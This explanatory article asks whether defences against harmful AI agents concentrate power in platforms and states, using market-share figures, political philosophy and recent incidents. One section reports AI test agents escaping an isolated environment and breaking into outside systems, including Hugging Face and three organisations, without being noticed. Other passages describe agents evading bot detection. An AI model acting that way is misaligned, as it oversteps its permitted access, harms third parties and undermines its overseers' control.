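# Does defensive AI concentrate power in the platforms and states that operate it?

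## Harmful AI agents and the defences built against them

Defensive AI consists of the AI systems, and the infrastructure around them, that companies and governments use to detect, block or contain harmful AI agents and attacks that people carry out with AI. Much of it grew out of older work against spam, fraud and malicious bots. That work was easier in one respect, because for most of the web's history the visitors who compared prices, filled in forms and paid were people, and a site lost few customers by blocking automated visitors. AI agents now do these things on people's behalf, so a company that blocks an agent may be turning away the person who sent it. A defence's operator is the company, government or group that runs it and sets its rules. Much of the dispute over defensive AI is about how much power operators gain over everyone else.

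### What an agent is, and why websites struggle to spot one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, in pursuit of a goal. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, and use ordinary software to turn the model's output into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how the two work in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with the agent's tools, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. A system that answers a question and stops has no such loop and isn't an agent under the study's definition.

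*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter criteria to the 30 prominent products it catalogued at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision and pursue a broad goal by splitting it into parts (in practice, using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions). It also had to change things outside the conversation and handle vague requests across a range of tasks.

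An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to find a train to Lyon for under 80 euros and buy the ticket. The agent opens a browser, searches, compares the options, and enters the traveller's name and card number. The railway's records list the traveller as the customer and may not show that an agent made the purchase.

A site's server receives little information about a visitor: a network address, a line of text identifying the browser, and a record of what the visitor does on the page. Many older bots were easy to recognise from the address or the line of text. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria explain in *FP-Agent* (2026) that browsing agents mostly drive a real browser of the same family as Chrome, so the line of text looks like that of a human visitor. Some also run on the user's own computer, so the address looks like that of a person at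 home.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well detection tools can distinguish agents from people. They built a decoy website and ran seven agents on it, five commercial and two open-source, about a thousand times each, to book flights, shop and post in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. The commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many of the world's websites, detected one of the seven agents. The researchers' own classifier, which used how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, detected all seven. Agents therefore still behave differently enough from people to be detected, but the students all came from one university, and Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people.

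Detecting an agent also doesn't show whether it is harmful. The classifier only identifies which product is being used, and the same product can buy one concert ticket for a fan or several hundred for a tout. Agents could disclose that they are AI, but Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 products they studied do so by default. Seven products have published, stable identifiers that a website could check, and six imitate ordinary human traffic.

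### The harm on record in 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security agency, published a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to publicly available attack software, combined with either cheap open-weight models, whose parameters people can download and run without the developer's permission, or access to commercial models through illegal resellers. The NCSC added that attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses, but that AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, which leaves less room for error at organisations that neglect basic security.

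On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, across several sectors of critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order directs it to, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). An earlier FBI alert, which JC Post republished in *FBI warning* (2026), described ARTEX, a freely available attack tool that lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. Its developer took it down in October, but copies, adapted versions and a paid edition stayed in circulation, so defenders cannot count on stopping such a tool at its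 source.

"A marked rise" and a list of affected sectors do not measure the rate of attack, and organisations that have just heard about AI agents may be quicker to report them. Still, two governments described much the same thing within a fortnight. Their warnings do not establish how much of the remedy lies in telling agents apart and how much in fixing the familiar weaknesses.

In July 2026 AI companies began to disclose cases in which, unlike in those warnings, nobody meant harm. On 21 July OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world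 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken through their isolation, whereas Anthropic and a testing partner had left an internet connection open by mistake and had told the models that there was none. Meta has also acknowledged that its models hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

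All this happened in tests before release, and Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards that the company puts on its public products, so the incidents don't predict how a shopping assistant will behave. They do show that an agent's intrusion can go unnoticed. Of the three organisations that Claude models entered, Anthropic managed to reach two, and neither had noticed. The incidents also show that an agent can do harm even when its principal means none. OpenAI is very well known and easy to find, but proof that it was behind those agents would not have shown that they were safe.

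### The defences and their operators

Operators have four main kinds of defence. The first is screening, which means deciding, request by request, whether an agent may enter a site or service. Operators often keep an allowlist of agents or organisations that they let through, and they block the rest or check them further. Some have begun to accept cryptographic signatures from agents under a scheme called Web Bot Auth. Any screen will produce some false positives, which are harmless agents that the operator treats as harmful.

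An identity requirement requires an agent to prove who runs it, or for whom it acts, before it may do something. The AI AGENT Act, a bill now before the US Senate, includes one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would make large platforms open interfaces to agents, but companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use those interfaces.

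Quarantine cuts a running agent off from networks, tools, accounts or computing power. The FBI wants organisations to contain automated attacks automatically because the attacks move so fast, as Constantin reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026). The NCSC goes further and envisions defensive AI agents that would themselves detect and contain breaches at machine speed, according to the Scottish technology publication Futurescot. In both cases, a machine would make the first decision to cut something off, and a person might review that decision afterwards.

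The remaining defence is to give defenders privileged access to strong models. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws, so a developer may reserve its best model for defenders it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Defenders are already benefiting from AI. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in early November of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, but also said that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month.

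Five kinds of operator run these defences, and each has its hand on a different switch:

- Content delivery networks, such as Cloudflare's, stand between websites and their visitors and can refuse a request before it reaches the site.
- Platforms, such as online marketplaces and social networks, control accounts and what their holders can do with them.
- Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can suspend a customer or withdraw a model. That reaches far, because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It does not reach an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded.
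- Cloud hosts rent out the computers on which many agents run, and can shut those computers down.
- States can run defences of their own and can put pressure on all the others. The European Commission, for one, can investigate AI developers and fine them, a power that Stanciuc describes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

### The argument that defence concentrates power

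The worry about these operators comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Harmful agents make some sorting of agents necessary.
2. Sorting works best at large scale, so few organisations will do it.
3. Whoever sorts agents gains control over other people's access.
4. That control is poorly checked.

Therefore, defence against harmful agents concentrates power in those who run it.

"Sorting" is deliberately broad, covering both a bank that asks for one more confirmation when a customer's agent sends money and a network that blocks every agent it doesn't recognise. The case for some sorting starts from the harm on record in 2026 and from two points that Reid and colleagues stress, that no central authority governs agents on the open internet and that an organisation's own controls stop at its boundary. A shop can therefore only decide how to treat other people's agents when they arrive,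 or let someone else decide. A critic would reply that a shop with sound security has little need to know whose agents they are, and the NCSC's remark about familiar weaknesses lends that reply some support.

If every site sorted its own visitors, no one would hold much power, but scale favours a few large operators. An operator that handles traffic for many websites can compare an agent's behaviour across all of them, while a small shop sees only a handful of visits and has nobody to study them. A large operator can also set the default. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how online shops treat agents, reports that one large network now blocks the bots it classifies as agents on pages that carry advertising, and does so automatically for new domains. Site owners who never open the settings therefore adopt the network's policy on agents. Such a network is a chokepoint if visitors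 cannot easily go around it, because its controller can then exclude others.

Refusing an agent also affects the person or firm it acts for. If an operator refuses the traveller's agent, the traveller can still buy the ticket by hand, though it takes longer. A firm that handles thousands of orders a day through agents, or a start-up whose whole product is an agent, may have no manual alternative, and a false positive could put it out of business. An operator is a gatekeeper if others need its permission in practice to reach users, services or tools. Senator Mark Warner, who introduced the AI AGENT Act, evidently thinks platforms can be gatekeepers for agents, since the bill would stop the platforms it covers from simply excluding outside agents or favouring their own.

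Control of this kind need not be alarming if something holds it in check. Website owners might switch to a rival network, a court might hear a complaint, or a regulator might demand reasons. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that such checks are weak. Without it, the first three premises describe something closer to a regulated utility, with few providers who can still be held accountable. The bill gives an example of what a check could look like. A platform that turned an agent away would have to report the denial to the Federal Trade Commission, and the decision would be open to administrative review. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill is still in committee and will probably change before it leaves.

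## What it means for a defence to concentrate power

An operator can have much power over other people's agents without carrying a lot of network traffic, having most of the customers or owning a very good model, and even all three together don't guarantee that power. People nonetheless say that a defence "concentrates power" when they see any one of them.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, draws on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. A network that refuses an agent can do so without the cooperation of the agent's principal, whereas a map service can influence which road drivers take, but they can ignore its advice.

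Their definition of *extreme* concentration requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This demanding definition is meant for scenarios such as AI-enabled coups. A company that screens shopping agents falls far short of it, but may still have a great deal of power over a firm that places all its orders through agents. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, instead emphasises the danger of a small group amassing huge amounts of "unchecked" power.

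For defensive AI, the definition has to work at smaller scales. A defence concentrates power to the extent that it leaves fewer independent actors deciding which agents may act online, and makes it easier for those actors to impose their decisions on the people affected. If ten thousand sites each adopt their own harsh rules, agents will struggle to operate, but power stays dispersed. A single firm that decides for everybody has fairly little power if a court can reverse its decisions within the hour.

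Centralised technology is therefore not the same as concentrated power. SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, is highly centralised. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, report that by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. It once refused access to La Poste, the French postal company, on the grounds that La Poste was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly, and SWIFT had to adopt an open-access model. The technology remained just as centralised, but SWIFT had lost much of its freedom to choose who could use it.

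Capability alone does not concentrate power either. Wang and colleagues built a classifier that is good at detecting agents, but they gain no power over anybody from it, because no website acts on its results.

### Counting decision-makers instead of customers

Market share is the easiest of these to mistake for power, because it can be expressed as a number. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly has an index of 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms has an index close to zero.

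Suppose that ten firms screen agents and each protects 10% of all sites. Each contributes 10² = 100, so the index is 1,000. Then suppose that eight of them import the same blocklist, a list of agents to refuse, and apply it automatically. No firm has gained or lost a customer, so the index of market shares is still 1,000. But the person or group that maintains the list now decides which agents are refused at 80% of sites, and the two remaining firms each decide for 10%. If shares are counted by decision-maker instead, the index is 80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600.

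Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large decision-makers that would produce the same figure. That number has fallen from ten to about one and a half. A false positive at one firm used to block a harmless agent's principal from 10% of sites, while a mistaken entry on the list now blocks them from 80%. The list's maintainer might be a volunteer with no revenue, who would not appear in a study of market shares.

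The market can also be more concentrated than the decisions. If a single vendor supplies screening software to every site but each owner sets the rules, the market is a monopoly but the decisions are widely dispersed, at least until owners start leaving the vendor's default rules in place. The table assumes that all sites are the same size.

| Arrangement | Index by firm | Index by decision-maker |
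|---|---|---|
| Ten firms, each with its own list | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eight of the ten import one blocklist | 1,000 | 6,600 |
| Eight import it, but three of them review every entry and decide for themselves | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One vendor serves 1,000 sites, and each site sets its own rules | 10,000 | 10 |
| The same vendor, but 700 sites keep its default rules | 10,000 | 4,903 |

In reality, sites differ in size, and a seller may care more about one big marketplace than about a thousand blogs. The index also covers only one sort of decision. The maintainer of a blocklist can exclude an agent but cannot get it admitted, since any firm may still refuse an agent that isn't on the list. Many sites already rely on shared lists, such as Cloudflare's, so it matters in practice who can overrule an entry.

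### What a hub lets its controller see and stop

The political scientists Farrell and Newman studied how states gain power from networks that businesses built for other reasons. In such networks a few nodes, the hubs, usually have far more connections than the rest. They distinguish two ways a state can use a hub, both of which depend on the hub being hard to avoid. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else, is the ability of a state with physical access to a hub, or legal authority over it, to obtain the information that passes through. The chokepoint effect is the ability to limit or penalise other people's use of the hub.

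This differs from the power of a large country that threatens to close its own market. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some that may have had no presence there. Farrell and Newman attribute the force of the sanctions largely to the importance of the United States in the global financial network.

Their theory is about states, but most of the mechanism could apply to other actors too. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence for any "actor" that can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A company that screens agents for many sites has such a position because it can see and refuse the agents' requests.

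The ability to block others and the ability to gather information about them need not go together. The maintainer of the blocklist can exclude an agent from 80% of sites without seeing any traffic. A service that collects attack reports from thousands of firms may learn a great deal about who is doing what but be unable to block anyone. Such a service can still gain power over others, so it isn't enough to look for operators that can block.

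A position in the network also gives only potential power. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could force internet hubs to hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off other states. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both if they agreed. European privacy law limits the data that internet providers may collect or store, and therefore what European governments can get from them. For defensive AI, this means that an operator's power may pass to a government. A government with authority over a large screening company could see agent traffic, and perhaps stop it, without building a system of its own.

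### Power that nobody has misused

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, holds that if an operator can exclude almost anyone, the people who depend on it have a complaint even if it has never excluded anyone unfairly. Pettit works in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its model of unfreedom is the relation between master and slave. A kindly master may leave a slave alone for years, but the slave does as he likes only as long as the master lets him. Republicans call this relation domination.

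*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) defines a person as free to do something or not to do it to the extent that nobody else has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in that choice. The ability is uncontrolled if nothing beyond the power-holder's own goodwill reliably prevents the interference, whether or not the interference would be cruel or random.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, has an image for this that fits screening almost literally. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors, including doors one doesn't mean to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Visitors who walk through meet no obstacle, but they get in because the doorkeeper allows it. For Pettit, interference can remove an option, replace it with a more burdensome one, or misrepresent it. An operator does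 the first by blocking an agent, the second by imposing a fee or an extra check, and the third by feeding the agent a false page.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that people have a clear complaint against this sort of power only when it extends to their basic liberties, the choices they need in order to flourish in their society, such as communicating and making contracts. These liberties vary with technology. The power to keep a firm's agents away from banks and marketplaces might count as power over a basic liberty, but the power to keep someone's agent off a crossword site hardly would. Pettit also argues that lifeguards, though they are there to keep swimmers alive, would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

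Many philosophers think it goes too far to count the mere capacity to interfere as domination, and that only misuse matters. Marilyn Friedman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) sets out, would count only actual or attempted arbitrary interference. If the capacity were enough, a gentle giant would dominate the neighbours he could overpower and a nurse would dominate the patients she could harm, so domination would be everywhere and hardly worth complaining about. Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit quotes, makes the related charge that republicans are upset about "some counterfactual world" in which the power-holder behaves badly. Stead and Hobbs lean the same way when they write that power has to be exercised before it does harm. It would be strange to say that every engineer at a cloud host wrongs its customers because the engineer could pull out a cable.

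Pettit answers Kolodny by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It is possible *that* firms will some day agree on a common blocklist, but nobody dominates anyone merely because this could happen. Once eight firms have installed the list, it is possible *for* its maintainer to exclude an agent, and the maintainer already holds that power. The encyclopedia describes a reply to the examples of the engineer and the giant that counts only what people can do without risking a penalty. On this view, an engineer who would lose the job and face a lawsuit doesn't have the relevant power, even though the cable is within reach.

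Another reply, from Victoria Costa, should move even someone who cares only about results. She points out that women who escape interference through ingratiation or avoidance would not count as dominated on Friedman's view. Other people's power still affected them, though no one used it. A start-up whose whole product is an agent might likewise avoid competing with a large operator, or criticising it in public, and the operator's record would show no misuse. It is hard to find out how often this happens, because there are no refusals to count.

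Philosophers still disagree about whether unused power is itself a wrong. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, takes a middle view: a benevolent master may leave the slave with much the same amount of freedom but makes that freedom less valuable. The dispute matters less for the question of who holds power, because both sides agree that the benevolent master has it. Evidence of misuse helps show how much harm an operator does or is likely to do, but a clean record doesn't show that the operator lacks power.

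### Three tests

If domination is power that nothing outside the holder controls, we can identify it by checking for outside controls. The literature suggests three, and each gives a test that applies to any operator.

**Discretion** is how far the operator can decide as it pleases. Frank Lovett argued in earlier work that power does not dominate if public and reliably enforced rules constrain it. An operator does well on this test if it has published its rules for blocking agents and someone else can hold it to them. A policy that the operator can rewrite overnight constrains it very little. Some discretion is unavoidable because rules cannot cover every attack, but it need not be arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, which has wide discretion but must account for its decisions by reference to known goals.

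**Exit.** Can those affected go elsewhere, and how easily? Lovett held that a worker who can easily find an equally good job depends too little on the present employer for domination to occur, and Kolodny also holds that easy escape makes unequal power less objectionable. With defensive AI, the answer depends on who is affected. Site owners are the screening firm's customers and may be able to switch to another firm. The people whose agents the firm refuses are usually not its customers and have no contract to cancel. In the blocklist example, they can only use the remaining 20% of sites. Competition among screening firms for site owners might even make things worse for these people, if owners prefer the strictest screen.

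**Contest.** Can those affected challenge a decision and get it reversed? Rules and predictability are not enough, as one of Lovett's own examples shows. A dominant group agrees to write its privileges into law and lets independent judges apply them faithfully. Everyone else now knows where they stand, which is an improvement, but they still have no say. An operator could likewise publish a rule that admits only its own agents and apply it faithfully. Republican political theorists therefore want officials to give reasons, everyone to have an equal chance to object, and an impartial body to hear the objections. For a blocked agent, this would mean that its principal learns of the block and the reason for it, and that someone independent can lift it in time, which in the concert example means before the concert.

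Passing one test can partly make up for failing another. A right of appeal matters little to a person who can switch spam filters in a minute, but a great deal to a firm with no alternative operator. An operator that fails all three tests has the kind of power feared in the argument about defensive AI, and most real operators will fall between that and passing all three.

### More concentrated than what?

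A defence concentrates power only relative to some alternative, and the obvious alternative is having no defence. People would still be subject to other people's power without one. In a society without law, according to the encyclopedia's entry on republicanism, relations between citizens would depend on the whim of whoever is stronger at the moment. An attacker who can enter a hospital's systems at will, with little chance of arrest, has power over its patients that passes none of the three tests. Tools such as ARTEX give that power to people with hardly any expertise. A defence that takes it away from attackers may reduce domination overall, even though the operator gains some power.

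A defence may also endanger freedom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit warns that a state without proper institutional limits can be a worse danger to freedom than anything it guards against. The operator's power differs from the attacker's in kind as well as in size. Dorothea Gädeke contrasts a mugger, who has the upper hand in one encounter, with someone whose power is backed by the social order. Most attackers resemble the mugger, since they have to keep finding new ways in and have no official standing. An operator's power lasts, and the law may support it. It is therefore harder to remove, even though an attacker may well do more damage in any one case.

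Hardly anyone proposes having no defence, so it is usually more informative to ask whether another defence would stop about as many attacks while leaving the operator with less power. Suppose that three of the eight firms that import the blocklist start reviewing its entries and deciding for themselves. The index by decision-maker falls from 6,600 to 3,000. If almost no additional attacks get through, the extra concentration was not needed for safety, but if many do, there is a trade-off between safety and concentration.

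### A monopolist with a perfect record

The hardest test of the definition is an operator that does everything right. Suppose one company screens agents for every site on the web. In ten years it has never refused a harmless agent, favoured its own products or misused what it saw. But it has no competitors, hears no appeals and can change its rules whenever it likes.

On the definition given here, power could hardly be more concentrated, because there is one decision-maker, the index is 10,000, and the company fails all three tests. Stead and Hobbs would not call this extreme concentration, because the company has not disempowered anyone, and on Friedman's view nobody could complain of domination. Anyone who shares Friedman's view will think the definition is unfair to the company.

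But it is hard to see how anyone could know that the record is perfect. If there are no appeals, the company alone decides which of the agents it refused were harmful, so a false positive counts as a success. Outsiders could confirm the record only if the company let them examine its decisions, which would already be a step towards letting them contest one.

Even if the record is genuine, the owners may sell the company, or a government may order it to exclude somebody. The banks that founded SWIFT wanted an efficient way to send messages, but they built a hub that Farrell and Newman count among the places where states can watch and exclude others. These are reasons to expect misuse later, so they should concern people who think that only misuse matters. The disagreement then remains only for a monopolist that is certain to stay benevolent forever, and no real operator can guarantee that.

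If such a company never makes a mistake, an independent appeal body would never have cause to overrule it. But the company would still have to pay for the appeals, it might be slower to change its rules during a new kind of attack, and attackers could study whatever it published. These drawbacks could justify leaving it some discretion. And if the only alternative were a web on which attackers operated freely, people might reasonably choose the monopolist even without checks, since freedom from domination is one good among several. They would be accepting concentrated power for the sake of safety, and they would still have good reason to press for the appeal body.

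## Whether effective defence needs a few large operators

No company screens agents for the whole web, but one is far ahead of its rivals in protecting websites. The second premise of the argument about defensive AI, that sorting works best at large scale and so few organisations will do it, could explain this lead. But a market can also shrink to a few firms for reasons that have little to do with how well they defend anyone. Breaking up large operators would reduce safety if they really do stop more attacks, but might reduce it very little if customers end up with them for other reasons.

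### How concentrated web protection is

W3Techs, which surveys the technology behind websites, tracks their use of reverse proxies, including content delivery networks. A reverse proxy is a server that receives requests to a site first and passes on those it accepts. On 16 July 2026, W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) reported that 23.9% of all websites used Cloudflare, as did 83.9% of those whose proxy service W3Techs could identify.

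How concentrated the market looks depends on whether sites without a proxy are counted. In a breakdown from 30 December 2025, W3Techs (2025) found that 74.5% of websites used none of the proxies it monitors. Among the rest, Cloudflare had 81.9%, Amazon's CloudFront 6.3%, Fastly 3.5% and Akamai 3.1%. The Herfindahl index for those sites is about 6,800, equivalent to one and a half equally large firms. If every site without a proxy counts as its own operator, the index drops to about 440, or some 23 equal firms. This second index understates concentration, since some of those sites surely leave screening to a hosting company or a plug-in. Even so, an agent that Cloudflare blocked everywhere could still reach most of the web.

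Cloudflare's share of all websites was 20.9% in that December count, so it grew by three percentage points in under seven months. Its share of identified proxies is lower among the 1,000 most popular sites, at 60.5%, perhaps because big companies have the resources to compare providers.

Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) measured the same market another way in *Detecting Bot Detection*. They looked up the network addresses of the million most popular domains, from a list dated 25 February 2026, and identified the addresses' owners. Cloudflare owned 40.0% of the address records they could match, Amazon 16.9%, and the five largest owners together 63.5%. A site with several addresses counts several times, and much of Amazon's share is ordinary hosting.

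They also came closer than anyone else cited here to measuring which companies block automated visitors. They sent automated browsers to the 10,000 most popular sites, and 1,554 sites refused at least one of them. On 919 of those sites, the refusal page identified the company whose product was responsible, and on 792 that company was Cloudflare. Most of Akamai's refusal pages don't name the company, so the count understates its share.

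McCabe (2026), in *Among European Companies That Use a CDN, Nearly 9 in 10 Use Cloudflare*, counted 44,143 European companies with an identifiable content delivery network and found that 89.6% of them used Cloudflare. Researchers have only begun to measure the infrastructure built for agents. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) applies the Herfindahl index to the hosting of servers that offer tools to agents, but the researchers could not fully observe servers that require a login.

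All these figures count customers, addresses or refusals, not decision-makers, so they may overstate how concentrated the decisions are.

### Why customers end up with the same few companies

An operator has to pay for detection models, engineers to maintain them and servers close to visitors, whether it protects a thousand sites or a million. If these cost ten million euros a year, the small operator would pay 10,000 euros per site and the large one 10 euros. Open-source defensive tools lower the cost for everyone, but someone still has to run them.

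Cloudflare's size also lowers its costs. In its annual report for 2025, the company says it uses idle network capacity to serve customers free of charge. Their traffic makes internet providers more willing to connect to Cloudflare, which reduces what it spends on bandwidth and on housing servers. Only about 332,000 of its millions of customers were paying at the end of 2025, so a new rival for small sites has to compete with a free service. Matthew Prince, its chief executive, expects agents to strengthen the effect. In results for investors in February 2026, he wrote that if agents are the web's new users, Cloudflare is "the platform they run on and the network they pass through". Chief executives tend to write this way to investors, but the saving from serving free customers is plausible.

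It is less clear that the money improves detection. Using one decoy website, Wang and colleagues built a classifier that beat Cloudflare's commercial product at detecting agents. Much of the blocking that Gundelach and colleagues observed was crude. Of the sites they visited, 798 blocked only Chromium, the open-source relative of Chrome, when it ran without a visible window. In that mode the browser identifies itself as "HeadlessChrome". When the researchers removed that word and tried again, 590 of the 784 sites that responded let the browser in. A rule that looks for one word costs almost nothing to write. Fixed costs probably give large operators more of an advantage in absorbing floods of junk traffic, which takes servers all over the world, than in telling one agent from another.

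Customers also want someone else to take the blame. A shop manager who hires the market leader can tell the board, the insurer and perhaps a court that the shop did what everybody does. Hiring a little-known firm is harder to defend after a breach, even if that firm was the better choice. This is true whether or not the contract shifts any legal liability. Some of the blame seems to pass to the provider. Cloudflare's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report for 2024, lists a real or perceived failure to prevent a breach among the risks to the company's reputation and business. It's hard to tell how much this motive matters, because few managers would give it as their reason.

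Default settings affect sites whose owners have no opinion about agents. Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default for its free customers, whereas Amazon sells its equivalent as an optional extra. Gundelach and colleagues found that 37.0% of the popular sites on Cloudflare's network blocked at least one of their automated browsers, compared with 16.3% on Amazon's and 5.1% on Google's. A site's popularity made hardly any difference. Some owners may choose Cloudflare because they want to block bots, so the default may not explain the whole gap.

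Customers who want to avoid blame for their choice, or who keep the default product, would tend to use large operators even if those operators defended no better than small ones. This helps explain why there are few operators, but it isn't evidence that effective defence depends on having only a few.

### What an operator learns from attacks on others

The better argument for size is that larger operators have more data on attacks. An operator that has seen an attack on one customer can recognise it when it reaches another, and the more customers it has, the more likely it is to have seen the attack before.

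The size of this advantage is easy to work out. Let *s* be the share of all sites that an operator protects, and suppose that an attack has struck *k* sites at random. The chance that any one of them lies outside the operator's network is 1 − *s*. The chance that all of them do is (1 − *s*)^*k*. So the operator has already seen the attack with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

| Operator's share of sites | After 1 site | After 10 sites | After 50 sites |
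|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

On average, the operator with 20% of sites first sees the attack when it reaches its fifth victim, and the operator with 1% when it reaches its hundredth, so the larger operator can start protecting its other customers much earlier.

But the benefit of further growth shrinks as an operator gets larger. After ten strikes, an operator that grows from 1% to 20% of sites adds about 80 percentage points to its chance of having seen the attack, while doubling to 40% adds only ten. The formula therefore gives a good reason to prefer a substantial operator to a tiny one, but a rather weak reason to want one operator for everybody.

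The formula doesn't depend on who owns the network either. If twenty operators with 1% of sites each immediately share reports of every attack they see, they cover 20% of sites and reach the same 89%. The advantage comes from pooling the data, which doesn't require a single owner. But the two arrangements distribute power very differently. When the index is calculated by decision-maker, one operator with 20% of sites adds 20² = 400, while twenty operators that share reports but decide independently add 20 × 1² = 20.

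These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that an operator recognises every attack that crosses its network. If it recognised only half of them, its effective share would be 10%, and its chance of having noticed the attack after ten strikes would fall from 89% to 65%. An operator half its size that missed nothing would do as well, so skill can substitute for size. Another assumption is that the attack looks much the same each time. If an agent reworked its method for every target, past sightings would be less useful to both large operators and pools.

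*Collaborating Against Common Enemies* (Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi, 2005) tested the assumption that attacks strike at random, using logs from 1,700 intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack. About 20% of the attacking addresses hit more than one network, and those addresses caused over 40% of all alerts. The other alerts came from addresses that hit only one network, so no other network in the study could have warned about them.

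Katti and colleagues also found that repeat attackers kept to particular sets of targets. The detection systems fell into stable groups of four to six that had attackers in common with each other but with almost no other systems. Sharing alerts within a group gave nearly all the benefit of sharing them with all 1,700 systems. An operator's chance of spotting an attacker early therefore depends on its share of the sites that attacker targets. A specialist that protects well under 1% of the web, but half the sites one attacker targets, would have an 88% chance of seeing the attack within its first three strikes.

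That finding favours small operators and modest pools. But it dates from when an address was a reasonable proxy for an attacker, and tools like ARTEX now let one person attack many targets at once. If such attacks are spread more widely and randomly, the simple formula describes them better and broad coverage is more useful.

### Why rivals do not simply pool what they see

*The Abuse Sharing Economy*, by Thomas, Amira and colleagues, describes how criminals often use one hijacked computer for several purposes, such as spam and fake accounts, and how industry groups already pool reports of such abuse through exchanges. But many firms are reluctant to share. *TRIDEnT* (2019), which proposes a decentralised system to give firms incentives to share, lists the reasons: competitors profit from detection work that the firm paid for, sharing takes staff and equipment, and even anonymised alerts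 can leak information about the sender.

The twenty small operators illustrate the free-rider problem. If one of them keeps its sightings to itself but still reads everyone else's, its own customers lose nothing. The others now cover 19% of sites instead of 20%, and their chance of having seen an attack after ten strikes falls from 89% to 88%, which they would hardly notice. But if all twenty do the same, each operator's chance falls back to 10%.

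Legal concerns also discourage sharing. In a survey by the security vendor Replica Cyber, 26% of respondents named the risk of leaking sensitive internal data as a barrier to sharing, and 25.5% named legal or liability concerns. Vendor surveys are a rough guide at best, but such worries are plausible for a company that has just suffered a break-in.

A pool is also vulnerable to false reports. An attacker who takes over one member can flood the others with false alerts, and a dishonest member could report a competitor's harmless agents. *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025) lists the trustworthiness of alerts from compromised members as an unsolved problem. As a precaution, the pool could wait until two members have reported the same attack, but on the assumptions used above, that lowers its chance of acting after ten strikes from 89% to about 61%. A single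 owner can trust its own sensors and act on the first sighting.

An accurate report of abuse achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, a review of more than fifty studies, criticises the tendency to treat the discovery of abuse as if it obliged whoever can stop it to do so. Network operators and the owners of hijacked machines have competing aims, and their incentives often determine how much they do voluntarily.

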